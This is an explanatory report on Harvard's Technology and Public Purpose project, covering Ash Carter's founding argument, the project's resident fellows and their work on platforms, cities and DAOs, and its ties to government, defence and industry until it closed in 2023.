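# Harvard's Technology and Public Purpose project as a route into technology governance

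## What the project was, why Ash Carter started it and how it ended

The Technology and Public Purpose project (TAPP) was a research and training programme at Harvard University on the social effects of new technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). Ash Carter, a physicist and former US Secretary of Defense, founded it in 2018. It closed in the summer of 2023 and no longer offers fellowships, though old lists may still include it.

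TAPP belonged to the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research centre inside the Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard's school of public policy. The centre works on international security, energy and the environment, and science and technology policy, and trains people for public service in those fields. It has close ties to the US defence establishment. Carter became its director in 2017, as the centre announced in *Former Secretary of Defense Ash Carter to Lead New Technology and Global Affairs Effort*. He succeeded Graham Allison, a former assistant secretary of defense, and his co-director was Eric Rosenbach, his former chief of staff at the Pentagon. Carter had a doctorate in theoretical physics from Oxford and had taught at the Kennedy School for many years between government jobs. He had held the Pentagon's third- and second-ranking posts before serving as secretary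 of defense from 2015 to 2017.

Carter told the Harvard Gazette in *Bending technology toward the light* (2020) that when he left the Pentagon, he asked himself what he could still contribute. He settled on technology, which he said could be a wonderful thing, "but that is not automatic".

### Carter's argument

Carter gave the fullest account of his reasons in an August 2018 lecture to the Aspen Strategy Group, a circle of American foreign-policy specialists. The Belfer Center published it as *Shaping Disruptive Technological Change for Public Good* (2018). He considered technical progress unstoppable, but he rejected the idea that it follows an inner logic of its own, except "directionally", in its rough course. He argued that which technologies develop fastest depends heavily on the mission that motivates and rewards the innovators. The missions he had in mind ranged from better health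 and cheap energy to selling advertising.

In Carter's youth, the US government could do much of the work of setting technology's mission, because most important technology came from America and most of that came from government work. Technology is now commercial and global, so companies have to supply some of the moral guidance, and officials cannot make good decisions without help from engineers. This is why Carter spoke of "public purpose" rather than "public policy", which to him suggested action by government alone.

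He backed this up with history. In his account, the move from farm to factory left most of those who went through it much better off, but it took decades, fed the rise of communism and the growth of urban ghettos, and failed in some countries, notably Russia. He credited its successes to reformers, who won child-labour laws, compulsory schooling, boards of public health and, in the United States, the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. Rules on food and medicines made mass production acceptable to customers who could no longer know who had made what they consumed. Carter thought the present wave of technology needed similar non-technical inventions.

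His other precedent came from his early career in subatomic physics. His mentors, including Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, belonged to the generation that built the atom bomb or came just after it. They were proud of the bomb because they believed it had ended one world war and deterred another, but they also knew it endangered humanity, so they went on to work on arms control, nonproliferation, missile defence and reactor safety. In an earlier essay, *What I Learned from the People who Built the Atom Bomb* (2017), Carter gave the examples of reconnaissance satellites, which let one country check that another is keeping an agreement, and containment vessels, which hold in radioactive leaks. He wanted software engineers and biologists to take on the same kind of responsibility. In the lecture, he complained that the founders of the digital industry had picked up from the counterculture a distrust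 of government and a belief that the public good would somehow emerge without it. He was more hopeful about the students he was meeting at Harvard and MIT.

Carter used social media as an example. Congress had questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, earlier that year, and Carter thought the hearings were a wasted chance to agree on a mix of self-regulation and informed government regulation. He sketched several ways a platform could choose what people see. It could maximise advertising revenue (the prevailing model), follow the user's past choices, follow the crowd, or let professional journalists choose. Users would switch between these options as they do between television channels, and pay accordingly, while a public commission would write some rules for all of them. He was wary of simply breaking Facebook up, since the resulting companies might compete for the lowest common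 denominator.

Carter demanded accountability for AI. He imagined telling the press, after an airstrike had mistakenly killed women and children, that the machine had made the error. Nobody would accept that, and he expected judges to be no more lenient with the designer of a driverless car. When engineers told him that nobody could trace how their system reached a recommendation, he told them to change the design. In *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), he wrote that designers can build moral considerations into algorithms, data sets and applications, so the newness and complexity of AI excuse nobody. This standard of responsibility is hard to dispute, but it is optimistic about the engineering, because tracing a decision through a large neural network is still a research problem and designers cannot add the ability on request.

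### Steering and stopping

If Carter was right that people can govern only the direction of technical progress, there is no point in asking whether anyone should build a given technology. It is coming anyway, and people can only add safeguards and rules and help those it hurts. TAPP adopted this framing. Carter and Frank Doyle, the dean of Harvard's engineering school, hosted a monthly working group of faculty from Harvard, MIT and other universities. The group's guiding question concerned the dilemmas created by "technology's unstoppable advances" (Carter and Doyle, 2019, *Boston Tech Hub Faculty Working Group Annual Report 2018-2019*).

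The premise is weaker than it looks, though, because people might be able to stop one technology, or hold it back for twenty years, even if nobody can stop technical progress as a whole. Carter's second claim suggests as much, since if rewards decide which technologies develop fastest, taking the reward away should slow one down. The physicists are also an awkward example for him, because arms control and nonproliferation go well beyond steering. Arms control limits weapons and bans some of them outright, and nonproliferation is an attempt to keep most countries from getting the bomb at all.

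Carter did accept limits in particular cases. He said he had issued a Pentagon directive requiring a human to make the decision whenever a system can use lethal force or assist in its use. He also spoke of choices about "where to draw the line" on editing the human genome. But he never discussed slowing or stopping the development of a technology in the lecture. The omission is odd because he worried that time was short, which is a reason to at least consider ways of gaining more. The problems of the factory age had taken decades to sort out, and he doubted that the present pace of change would allow that long. The atomic bomb's builders had done most of their work to address its dangers after the weapon existed.

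Carter came closest to replying when he addressed the Google employees who had resisted working on AI for the Pentagon, since refusing to work on something is a small way of trying to stop it. He told them that his directive governed the department's conduct. He also argued that they understood the technology better than anyone, so they ought to help steer its use as the atomic scientists had. Google's work in China, he claimed, already amounted to indirect work for the Chinese army. *America Needs to Align Technology with a Public Purpose* (2018), a shorter version for the general public, adds that the employees would be defending their fellow citizens by working with the Pentagon.

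The argument about steering has some force, because if the best engineers stay away, the Pentagon will probably go ahead with worse ones. The argument about China works only against someone who is content with Google's business there, and an employee could consistently object to both that business and Pentagon work. Neither argument applies to restraint that governments agree on, which the arms controllers wanted.

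At a Harvard forum in October 2018, the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney raised a separate doubt, arguing that technology firms' duties to their stockholders may override their responsibility to the public (The Harvard Crimson, 2018). Carter answered that the idea of shareholder value as a corporation's only purpose was "cracking". Sweeney replied that a company's professed social conscience is not enough. Carter's own account of what drives innovation supports her position. As long as advertising is profitable, appealing to companies' conscience does not change their incentives, so changing their behavior depends mostly on the regulation that Carter also wanted.

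### Beliefs, work and people

TAPP condensed Carter's argument into three beliefs, which the centre still sets out on its page *Technology and Public Purpose*. The first is that technology will advance regardless and bring progress for some, but not necessarily for all, so we have an obligation to foresee the dilemmas and find solutions. The second is that no single remedy is enough, and the solutions that work combine government regulation with industry self-governance. The third is that the next generation of leaders in technology and policy must act, and that they need support and inspiration. This third belief helps explain why a project about technology governance put so much of its effort into people.

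The project's work consisted of research, convening and training. The research included factsheets, which were short primers on a technology and the policy questions around it. Carter wrote in the Belfer Center's *Annual Report 2019* that TAPP had produced them at the request of members of Congress and other policymakers, on subjects such as machine learning, genome editing and solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). Each covered the technical basics as well as privacy, safety, accountability and inclusion.

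TAPP brought together academics, company heads, investors and officials, most regularly through its faculty working group. The group discussed one technology at a time in autumn and possible policies in spring. TAPP also gave an award, the Tech Spotlight, to technologists who had tried to make their products serve the public. Carter told the Harvard Gazette that the first round drew over 200 applications from 18 countries. The winners were Google, for a kit meant to help developers use AI responsibly; Thorn, for software that helps police find child-trafficking victims; and the International Society for Stem Cell Research, for a guide to ethical research. All three acted before any regulator made them, which was the half of Carter's programme that Sweeney had doubted.

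TAPP trained people through its work with students and its resident fellowships, in which fellows spent an academic year at Harvard on their own projects. Carter also taught a course, *Practical Solutions for Technology's Public Dilemmas*, which covered the same three fields as the project: digital technology, biotechnology, and jobs and training. He expected biotechnology to repeat the early internet years, with cheap laboratory services and venture capital letting people build on science they had not learned, free of the norms that come with public research money. On jobs, he liked to tell engineers working on the driverless car to save some energy for the "carless driver". The project's researchers went beyond these three fields, and by 2021 they were also writing about batteries, floating wind turbines and satellite constellations, according to the Belfer Center's *Annual Report 2021*.

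The project had a staff of about half a dozen people. In *From the Director*, Carter (2018) introduced Laura Manley as its first director, and she held the post until August 2021. The centre listed no director after her, only an associate director, Amritha Jayanti, under Carter as faculty director.

It is unclear who paid for TAPP. The Belfer Center named no funder in its annual entries on the project for 2021, 2022 and 2023, although in 2023 it named the foundations behind another project, Russia Matters. Shortly before Carter arrived, Robert and Renée Belfer made a series of gifts, which the centre said would endow his professorship and support student aid, research and policy work by faculty. The announcement predates TAPP and does not show that any of the money went to it.

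### From launch to closure

TAPP was running by August 2018, the date on the printed lecture that lists Carter as its faculty director and Manley as its director. That December, Digital.gov, a US government website, still called TAPP "newly launched" and quoted its mission statement in a notice for a talk by Manley in the *Emerging Technology Leadership Series* (2018). The working group met through the academic year 2018–19. The first resident fellows came in 2020 and finished in May 2021.

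That August, TAPP and the Shorenstein Center, the Kennedy School's centre for media and politics, started the Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative, which looked for policies and forms of self-governance for digital platforms. The Tech Spotlight award ran from 2019 to 2021, after which the team "pressed pause", according to the Belfer Center's Tech Spotlight website.

Carter died suddenly on 24 October 2022. In November Rosenbach and Venkatesh Narayanamurti, a former director of the centre's science policy programme, took over as faculty directors. They planned to continue the project. In the Belfer Center's *Annual Report 2022* the project said it would carry Carter's mission forward, and its priorities for 2023 included digital platforms and the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law on American semiconductors and research. On 5 May 2023 it held a summit in Cambridge for more than 175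 people, partly in tribute to Carter. Jayanti's account of the summit, *Summit Envisions a Future of Public Purpose-Driven Innovation* (2023), ends with a promise to "carry the torch forward".

TAPP ended within months. In its *Annual Report 2023*, the Belfer Center stated that the project was no longer active as of summer 2023, but gave no reason or exact date. The project's entry also listed its staff and the year's publications, including a final report from the internet governance initiative in July.

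Meghan O'Sullivan, who led the centre's work on the geopolitics of energy, became its director that July, and Rosenbach's time as co-director ended. O'Sullivan wrote that she would focus on where great-power competition, technology and geopolitics, and the energy transition overlap, while continuing some of the work outside that area. Rosenbach founded a programme on defence, emerging technology and strategy, which took over the defence policy issues of an older Defense Project. TAPP may have ended because Carter had died or because the new director had other priorities, but the Belfer Center did not make either connection in its report, nor did it present Rosenbach's programme as a replacement for TAPP.

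The internet governance initiative outlasted the project that had helped to start it and stayed active until 2024, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Democracy and Internet Governance*. In September 2024 the Belfer Center launched the Program on Emerging Technology, Scientific Advancement, and Global Policy (Belfer Center 2024).

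## The fellowships: who was chosen, what they did and what they wrote

TAPP's resident fellowship ran for three academic years, from 2020 to 2023. Anyone with a demonstrated interest in technology and public purpose could apply, whatever their discipline. According to the Belfer Center's *TAPP Fellows Showcase*, the fellows came from government, industry and civil society. When the centre announced the second and third classes, it did not mention a stipend, the number of applicants or how it chose among them.

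The appointment was nominally for one year, which meant nine or ten months at Harvard. Fellows attended workshops on research methods and practical skills, gave talks to one another and met people from other technology policy fellowships. They spent most of the year on projects they designed themselves, with set phases and milestones and a mentor from TAPP's circle or the wider university. Luca Giani, a biotech founder, studied how to make research on neurodegenerative disease more effective. His mentor was Robert Langer, an MIT professor and co-founder of Moderna, according to the programme of the Belfer Center's *Technology and Public Purpose Summit 2023* (2023).

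Every fellow had to produce something by the end, in any form, and the results ranged from opinion articles to software. Each class then presented its work in public, the first two online in April 2021 and April 2022, and the third at the summit in May 2023. At the online showcases, Carter led a discussion with the whole class, and the fellows hosted sessions with outside guests. Jake Taylor, for example, interviewed Michael Kratsios, a former US chief technology officer, about the tools a government can use to steer new technology.

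### The three classes

The first class had seven fellows. The Belfer Center said the second also had seven, but its *Announcing 2021-2022 Class of TAPP Fellows* names only six. Six is probably right, since the centre's *Annual Report 2021* gives the same number and six people presented projects the following April. *Announcing the 2022-2023 Class of Technology and Public Purpose Fellows* names five for the third class. By the end of 2022 the centre counted only four in residence, and the fifth, Kevin Parker, had no session at the summit. He may have left early or never taken up the place. Across the three classes, 18 fellows were named, and 17 of them have a known project.

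The centre also used the title "TAPP Fellow" more loosely. In its 2022 annual report it gave the title to Doug Calidas, then chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, though he was in none of the three classes and was probably a non-resident. Susan Winterberg already had the title in February 2019, more than a year before the first class arrived.

Most of the fellows had already established careers. Among the eleven in the last two classes, Livio Valenti and Giani had co-founded biotech companies, Conrad Kramer had sold a startup to Apple, Sarah Hubbard had managed products at Apple and Microsoft, and Stephen Larrick worked for an urban technology startup. Leisel Bogan had advised Senator Mark Warner on cybersecurity. Francella Ochillo, a lawyer, ran a non-profit for better broadband, and Afsaneh Rigot was a researcher at the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19. Parker had worked in policy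 research at Georgetown University. Aviv Ovadya was an independent technologist who had worked on social media at the University of Michigan. Only Helena Rong, a doctoral student in urban planning, was still in training.

Their subjects were as mixed as their backgrounds:

| Subject | Fellows and projects |
|---|---|
| Online platforms | Clare Bayley: bans on sexual content; Ovadya: how platforms rank posts and make rules; Rigot: design for people at risk; Bogan: disinformation and Congress |
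| Cities, transport and internet access | Rebecca Williams: surveillance in "smart cities"; Larrick: who controls city data; Rong: blockchain in urban planning; Devin Gladden: self-driving test vehicles; Ochillo: the digital divide |
| Government and research policy | Mark Lerner: technologists in government; Taylor: tax credits for research |
| Business and investment | Liz Sisson: venture capital; Valenti: companies built on scientific discoveries |
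| Health | Flavia Chen: public health data; Giani: neurodegenerative disease |
| Energy | Kramer: software for installing home solar panels |
| Decentralised organisations | Hubbard: their uses and legal position |

Only two of these projects were strictly about AI, although the centre listed ethical AI among the fields a fellow might choose. Ovadya's counts because machine learning drives the ranking of social media posts, and Gladden's was about self-driving vehicles. Williams dealt with facial recognition as one of several city technologies, and Bogan's session covered AI along with much else that Congress was struggling to regulate. None of the 17 studied the safety of general-purpose AI models, partly because the centre had picked all three classes before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

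### What the fellows made

Sisson, who has also worked as an investor and chief operating officer at the venture fund Urban Us, studied a question that TAPP had already put to its faculty working group. Campbell and Winterberg (2019) wrote the briefing for that session, *Does Venture Capital Have a Public Purpose Responsibility for Tech Startups?* Sisson and two graduate assistants interviewed investors in North America, the European Union and Israel whose firms managed from $30 million to more than $3 billion, as she recounts in the Belfer Center's *Public Purpose and VC*.

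She and her team then built the Venture Capital Public Purpose Indicator, a software questionnaire that came with a playbook and was meant for investors to use alongside their usual checks before funding a startup. Its questions cover the environment, labour, inequality, privacy, security, diversity, governance and corruption, according to the Belfer Center. Sisson wrote on the center's website that, given what she knew of the industry, it made no sense to spend the year devising standards or regulation to make venture capitalists more ethical. She called the tool a "middle ground between what I think is needed and what is practical."

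An investor who learns from the questionnaire that a startup will harm its workers can still make money by funding it, so the tool mainly helps investors who already care. Latanya Sweeney had seen the same weakness in corporate conscience generally. Sisson seems to have felt this too, arguing in a later essay, *VCs are gatekeepers to capital*, that the biggest problems may go unsolved unless investors and startups get some reward for thinking ahead.

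Lerner argued that hiring technical staff directly "might be a silver bullet" for the federal government's technology problems, in an article excerpted in the Belfer Center's *Technology and Public Purpose Fellowship Recap* (2021). The phrase fits a little awkwardly with one of TAPP's three founding beliefs, that there are no silver bullets, but his case followed from Carter's view that officials cannot decide well without engineers. At his showcase session, current and former officials discussed how agencies could hire and keep technical staff. Lerner also recorded a podcast, Fellow Fellow, in which he interviewed the other fellows about their projects.

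Rigot studied the effects of communication technology on LGBTQ people in the Middle East and North Africa. Designers usually treat people in danger as edge cases. Her method, Design From the Margins, puts them first. She argues that other industries have designed successfully around their extreme cases. Representatives of WhatsApp and the dating app Grindr joined her session at the 2022 showcase, according to the Belfer Center's *Perspectives on Public Purpose* (2022), so she had at least reached companies that could apply her method.

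Hubbard published more than anyone else in the third class. She wrote about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups whose members manage shared money or projects, usually by voting with tokens on a blockchain. DAOs fit badly into American law, which is written for organisations with a legal form and someone in charge. For *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Policy Considerations in the United States* (2023), Hubbard studied 12 DAOs, interviewed 20 contributors and reviewed existing legislation, then suggested directions for policymakers. In April 2023 TAPP and Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics hosted a three-day conference on DAOs, with participants from five continents (Belfer Center, *DAO Harvard Conference Recap*, 2023).

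Two more publications came out in TAPP's last weeks. *Toward Equitable Ownership and Governance in the Digital Public Sphere* (Spelliscy, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) discussed the ownership of online platforms, and *Case Profiles of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Hubbard, Trivedi and Sharma, 2023) described individual DAOs. On a related subject, *Deep-Dive Into CityDAO* (Rong and Mao, 2023) examined an experiment in owning land collectively through a DAO.

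### Ovadya on who decides and what gets rewarded

Ovadya's 2021–22 fellowship produced the work closest to AI governance. It covered who should make the most contested rules for platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, and which posts their ranking systems should promote.

His answer to the first was "platform democracy". He published the Belfer Center paper *Towards Platform Democracy* on 18 October 2021, according to Equality by Lot (2022), a blog about choosing decision-makers by lottery, though he had circulated a two-page version privately since 2020. In it, he argued that neither chief executives nor governments are good judges of what billions of people may say, because executives answer to their companies and politicians gain or lose by the rules. Ordinary voting does not help much either, since hardly anyone voted when Facebook once held referendums on its policies.

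He proposed citizens' assemblies instead. An assembly is a group of ordinary people, selected by lottery to resemble the whole population, who are paid to study one question and make recommendations. Ireland had used one on abortion, France on climate policy and South Korea on nuclear power.

Ovadya worked through the example of political advertising on Facebook in the United States. The company pays an independent organisation a fixed sum to run an assembly on which political ads to allow, and with what targeting. Before the assembly meets, Facebook commits to a response, such as carrying out every recommendation that wins over 70% of the vote, or explaining in detail why it has rejected any that wins over 50%. The organisers invite users to sign up and choose about 100 of them by lottery. The members spend one to three weekends learning from experts, officials, campaigners and the company,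 then at least one more weekend debating in small groups with trained facilitators before they vote. Ovadya thought the process could take less than three months.

Most of the proposal's force depends on that commitment. If Facebook promises only to explain its refusals, the process is just an elaborate opinion survey, and Facebook still makes the decision. Even if it promises to obey the result, it still chooses which questions to hand over. Ovadya suggested that a body like Facebook's Oversight Board, the panel of experts that reviews its moderation decisions, could set the agenda. That would help if the company agreed to it.

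On the second question, Ovadya (2022) noted in *Bridging-Based Ranking* that most platforms choose posts by predicting what each user will click on, comment on or keep watching. Since people pay attention to threats and insults, this rewards whoever supplies them, including politicians and journalists. He found the popular remedies inadequate. A chronological feed rewards those who post the most. Letting users pick their own ranking system, much as Carter had suggested in 2018, gives them more control but does little to change what politicians and journalists gain from being divisive.

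Bridging-based ranking would promote posts that get a good reception from people who usually disagree. Suppose a platform has 900 users in a green party and 100 in a blue party, and has to order three posts:

| Post | Greens who like it | Blues who like it | Total likes | Lower of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the blue party | 810 (90%) | 5 (5%) | 815 | 5% |
| Compromise on immigration | 540 (60%) | 55 (55%) | 595 | 55% |
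| Picture of a puppy | 630 (70%) | 70 (70%) | 700 | 70% |

A system that ranks posts by likes puts the attack first, and so does one that shows green users what other greens like. A simple bridging rule scores each post by its approval in whichever party likes it less, which puts the attack last, below the compromise. A real system would have to infer the groups from people's behaviour, and it could do this without analysing what the posts say. Ovadya counted this as an advantage in countries whose languages software handled badly.

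The puppy post would rank highest under this rule, but a feed of such posts would do little for democracy. Ovadya particularly wanted to reward agreement on divisive topics, so a platform would need a further rule to favour posts about them. More seriously, ranking by approval would bury posts by someone who is right to defend an unpopular minority but gets little approval from the other side for years. Clyde (2022) objected to an early version of the proposal in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*. In *Bridging Systems*, which Ovadya began as a fellow, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) stress that they want to make conflict more constructive without removing it. That aim is reasonable, but a platform cannot use approval scores alone to distinguish constructive arguments from merely inoffensive ones.

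The premise is also uncertain. Ovadya acknowledged that researchers disagree about how much division recommendation systems cause. If cable television or the electoral system matters more, better ranking will achieve less than he hoped.

He also argued that bridging might help a company please advertisers, calm regulators, keep users longer and spend less on moderation, for which Meta was paying one contractor over $500 million a year. He conceded that these benefits might not persuade managers whose pay depends on short-term results. His two proposals are connected, since he wanted the affected public to decide, through an assembly, what the ranking should reward.

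### What became of the two ideas

Platforms have used bridging mostly to select comments and notes. Ovadya pointed to signs that Facebook was experimenting with comments that appealed to a diverse audience, and to Birdwatch, a Twitter system in which users write notes on misleading posts. Birdwatch favours notes that people with different perspectives rate as helpful. In an early study he cited, the ratings of enough Birdwatch users came fairly close to those of professional fact-checkers. Twitter later renamed the system Community Notes, and in January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its outside fact-checkers in the United States with something similar. This is a success for the technique, but Ovadya cannot take credit for inventing it, because Twitter launched Birdwatch in January 2021, before his fellowship began. It also falls well short of his proposal, since choosing the note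 under a post does not change how the post itself is ranked.

Researchers have extended the idea. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), for instance, proposes using bridging to promote replies to false or harmful posts, because a reply helps only if people on the other side both see it and believe it. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University has published *Bridging Systems*.

Platform democracy had a slower start. Ovadya (2022) mentioned in *Towards Platform Democracy*, the abstract of a talk that June, that he was working with large platforms on pilots but could not share the details. Late that year, Meta and Stanford University brought together about 6,000 people from 32 countries to deliberate online about bullying in virtual reality, and in 2023 they held another forum on generative AI. Both forums had randomly selected participants and expert briefings, but Meta did not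 commit to following the results.

AI companies ran smaller experiments in 2023. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. They used Polis, a tool that groups voters by their opinions and identifies statements with support across the groups. Ovadya had cited Polis as an example of bridging, but it is older than his fellowship too, so at most he was early in arguing for methods that the companies then tried. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (Ovadya, 2023) made the same case for AI directly. The company kept the final say in all of these experiments, which is what he most wanted to change.

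### Non-resident fellows and Carter's course

TAPP also appointed non-resident fellows, who kept their jobs and contributed expertise to its research and programmes. They were generally more senior than the residents. The Belfer Center's *Senior Tech Leaders Join Harvard Kennedy School's Technology and Public Purpose Project* lists eight in autumn 2020. There were twelve the next year and nine in 2022. The fellows included DJ Patil, who had been the first US chief data scientist, and Nick Sinai, a former deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House. Chris Lynch, another fellow, had founded the Defense Digital Service, a team of software engineers at the Pentagon, and was running the defence software company Rebellion Defense. Lisa Gelobter had been chief digital service officer at the Department of Education.

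AI was better represented among the non-resident fellows than among the residents. The Belfer Center's *Technology and Public Purpose Project 21-22 Class of Non-Resident Fellows* includes Gretchen Greene, a lawyer and computer vision scientist who advised governments on AI, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Karen Hao. Quiñonero Candela had been the technical lead for responsible AI at Facebook until September 2021. Hao, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, had published a nine-month investigation of Facebook's responsible AI work in March 2021, finding that the company had failed to prioritise work on how its algorithms amplified misinformation and extremism. Both were fellows in the year when Ovadya was writing about Facebook's ranking system.

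Carter's course on technology's public dilemmas gave Harvard students a broader version of the same training. It began with past successes and failures in governing technological change, then covered the project's three fields, with topics including AI, cybersecurity, genome editing and biological weapons. Carter wanted students to come up with practical solutions that combined public and private action, and his assignments stressed writing and speaking.

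## How the project connected Harvard with government, defence and industry

Chris Lynch, one of TAPP's non-resident fellows, had led the Defense Digital Service under Carter at the Pentagon. It was one of three bodies that Carter set up as secretary of defense to bring outside technologists into the department's work. The other two were the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), which finds commercial technology for the military, and the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. All three predated TAPP and gave Carter many of the contacts he later brought to it.

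### From the Pentagon to Cambridge

When Carter opened DIUx's east coast office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in July 2016, he described how the unit worked. It posted a problem on its website, and any company could propose a solution. Promising companies then pitched to the unit with the same slides they would show investors. DIUx negotiated a research award, without taking a stake in the company, and tried to provide the money within 60 days of the first meeting. It also looked for a part of the military to share the cost, so that the prototype would have a customer when it was finished.

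In the Department of Defense's *Remarks On Opening DIUx East and Announcing the Defense Innovation Board*, Carter said that the staff had begun work on 15 prototypes in this way and had signed the first agreement in 31 days. That agreement was with Halo Neuroscience, the maker of a headset that stimulates the brain electrically to help it adapt to training. His main measure of success, though, was how much new technology reached the troops, and signing an agreement quickly is weak evidence of that.

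Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, Google's parent company, chaired the Defense Innovation Board. Its members included Jeff Bezos of Amazon and three people from Cambridge: Cass Sunstein of Harvard Law School, the MIT computer theorist Danny Hillis and the geneticist Eric Lander. Carter asked them to find business practices that the Pentagon could copy. His model was Hack the Pentagon, a pilot that had invited outside hackers to look for weaknesses in the Defense Department's networks.

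In the speech, Carter had already stated the premise behind TAPP, that technology had become commercial and global. In 2016 he concluded that the Pentagon had to court technology companies to stay ahead of Russia and China. Two years later, at Harvard, he started from the same facts and asked what the companies owed the public. He had also wanted "on-ramps and off-ramps" so that technical people could serve in the department for a time and then leave. Lynch followed that pattern when he moved to Rebellion Defense.

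TAPP gained expertise from such people for its research and events. It is harder to find what government or industry gained in return. In 2021 the Belfer Center thanked the non-resident fellows for contributing "significantly" to the project's mission, but it did not credit them with any specific change in a government office or a company.

### Responsibility for military AI

TAPP shared the Belfer Center's *Ash Carter at MIT* (2019), a video of Carter speaking on the ethics of AI. His views on military AI came out of his Pentagon career. In November 2012, as deputy secretary, he signed *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a directive he liked to cite. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define what level is appropriate. A ship's crew may switch on a system that shoots down incoming missiles without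 a person approving each shot, because people would be too slow. Senior officials may also approve other autonomous weapons after a review.

The directive is looser than Carter's 2018 summary of it, in which he said that a human must make the decision. He used the directive to reassure Google employees who did not want to work for the Pentagon, and anyone who took him at his word would have expected a firmer limit than the department had adopted.

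Carter's position was stronger when he refused to let officials or designers blame the machine, but accepting blame for what a machine did does not give anyone control over it. A commander could take full responsibility for a weapon whose actions nobody could predict, and the victims would be no better off. Carter's demand for traceable systems would help to provide that control where engineers can meet it.

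### Advice to Congress

TAPP's factsheets were its most regular written advice to policymakers. In 2021 it published new ones on batteries, vaccine platforms and differential privacy, a way of releasing statistics about a group without revealing information about individuals in it. In 2022 it added one on social media recommendation algorithms and updated its factsheet on AI and machine learning. Staff also researched brain-computer interfaces and anti-ageing drugs.

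Members of Congress had asked for the early factsheets, but it is unclear whether they used them. TAPP did not name a committee or agency that relied on one in its entries in the centre's annual reports for 2021 and 2022. It reported only that it had "engaged" several congressional offices and federal agencies. Other parts of the centre were more specific. The director of its Korea Project testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2022, and one of its health security experts sent comments on a Senate committee's draft pandemic bill (Belfer Center, 2022). The centre's communications staff also sent briefs and research primers to committee staff, so the factsheets may have had readers who were not recorded.

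The project's best-documented contact with Congress concerned how legislators get advice on science and technology. TAPP examined the subject in a 2019 report, *Building a 21st Century Congress*. That December, Laura Manley, then TAPP's director, testified at a House science committee hearing on how to improve such advice. One option was to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress until it lost its funding in 1995.

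An invitation to testify is good evidence that a committee took the work seriously, but not that the committee acted on it. TAPP evidently thought the problem remained, because it listed Congress's scientific expertise among its 2022 research priorities.

### Meetings, study groups and awards

The Boston Tech Hub working group met eight times each in 2021 and 2022. By then it included senior Boston-area decision makers as well as professors. The 2021 sessions dealt with recommendation algorithms, mRNA therapies, offshore energy, climate extremes and organ-on-a-chip technology, which grows human cells on small devices to imitate an organ. They also covered "data dividends", or paying people for the data companies collect about them, and reform of Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post. The autumn 2022 programme included virtual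 reality, smart wearables, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

These meetings led mostly to more work by TAPP. Recommendation algorithms and data dividends were session topics in 2021 and also subjects of TAPP's factsheet research. At the end of 2022, several factsheets on that autumn's topics were awaiting publication. No law, agency rule or company policy is known to have come out of the meetings.

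Doug Calidas's study group gave students a closer view of legislation. Over six sessions, he taught them about the origin and promise of the CHIPS and Science Act, drawing on Senate experience that few academics have. TAPP also worked with congressional offices and agencies on the act, but it described its aim as trying "to understand" how to advance the law's goals. This suggests that TAPP learned from officials at least as much as it advised them. Congress had already passed the law, so TAPP could influence only its implementation.

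The Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative was more ambitious. From January to April 2022, TAPP and the Shorenstein Center met experts, officials, technology companies and civil society groups to discuss what they called the right to speak, the right to truth and the right to safety. These rights conflict, since a platform that removes more falsehoods will also remove more speech, so it made sense to include people with different priorities. The work led to a final report in July 2023, but TAPP was closing by then, and its staff had little chance to press the findings on Congress or the companies.

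The Tech Spotlight gave the project another link to industry, but it rewarded work the winners had already done. The award might have encouraged other companies to do similar work, though nobody seems to have checked.

### Security ties and independence

TAPP did little work on defence, even though Carter, who ran it, was a former defense secretary. None of its 17 known resident projects was about weapons or the armed forces, and the working group's listed topic closest to national security in those two years was quantum-resistant codes. The direct links were elsewhere in the Belfer Center. In 2022 the centre's Intelligence Project hosted 16 fellows from 13 intelligence agencies and helped arrange sessions for the centre's fellows with the directors of the CIA and the National Security Agency. TAPP fellows were therefore well placed to meet people from the security world, but more because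 of Carter and the centre than because of TAPP's own programme.

Such close ties can compromise a research centre's independence. Former officials may go easy on policies they wrote, and a centre that needs companies and agencies at its meetings has a reason not to offend them. Carter was judging Pentagon rules on autonomous weapons that he had signed himself. He was also a director of General Electric, which makes engines for military aircraft, and Lynch's company sold software for defence. The Carnegie Corporation and the Stanton Foundation funded the centre's work on Russia, and the MacArthur Foundation funded its research on nuclear deterrence. The centre's energy researchers held an annual workshop with senior officials of the oil company BP. According to the Belfer Center, in 2025 it was spending part of the Belfer family's gifts through an Innovations in National Security Fund.

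None of this proves that anyone changed a conclusion to please a donor or an employer, and the foundations are not arms makers. TAPP's choice of whom to criticise is more informative. It was willing to challenge technology companies. Carter attacked Google's work in China, Aviv Ovadya wanted to take decisions away from Facebook's managers, and Karen Hao became a non-resident fellow after exposing failures in Facebook's work on responsible AI. TAPP's record of criticising the Pentagon is much thinner. Nobody in the resident fellowship studied whether the Pentagon's rules for military AI were adequate, even though Carter was unusually well placed to help. This gap may be innocent, since the fellows chose their own projects and most had civilian careers, but it is also what a critic would predict.

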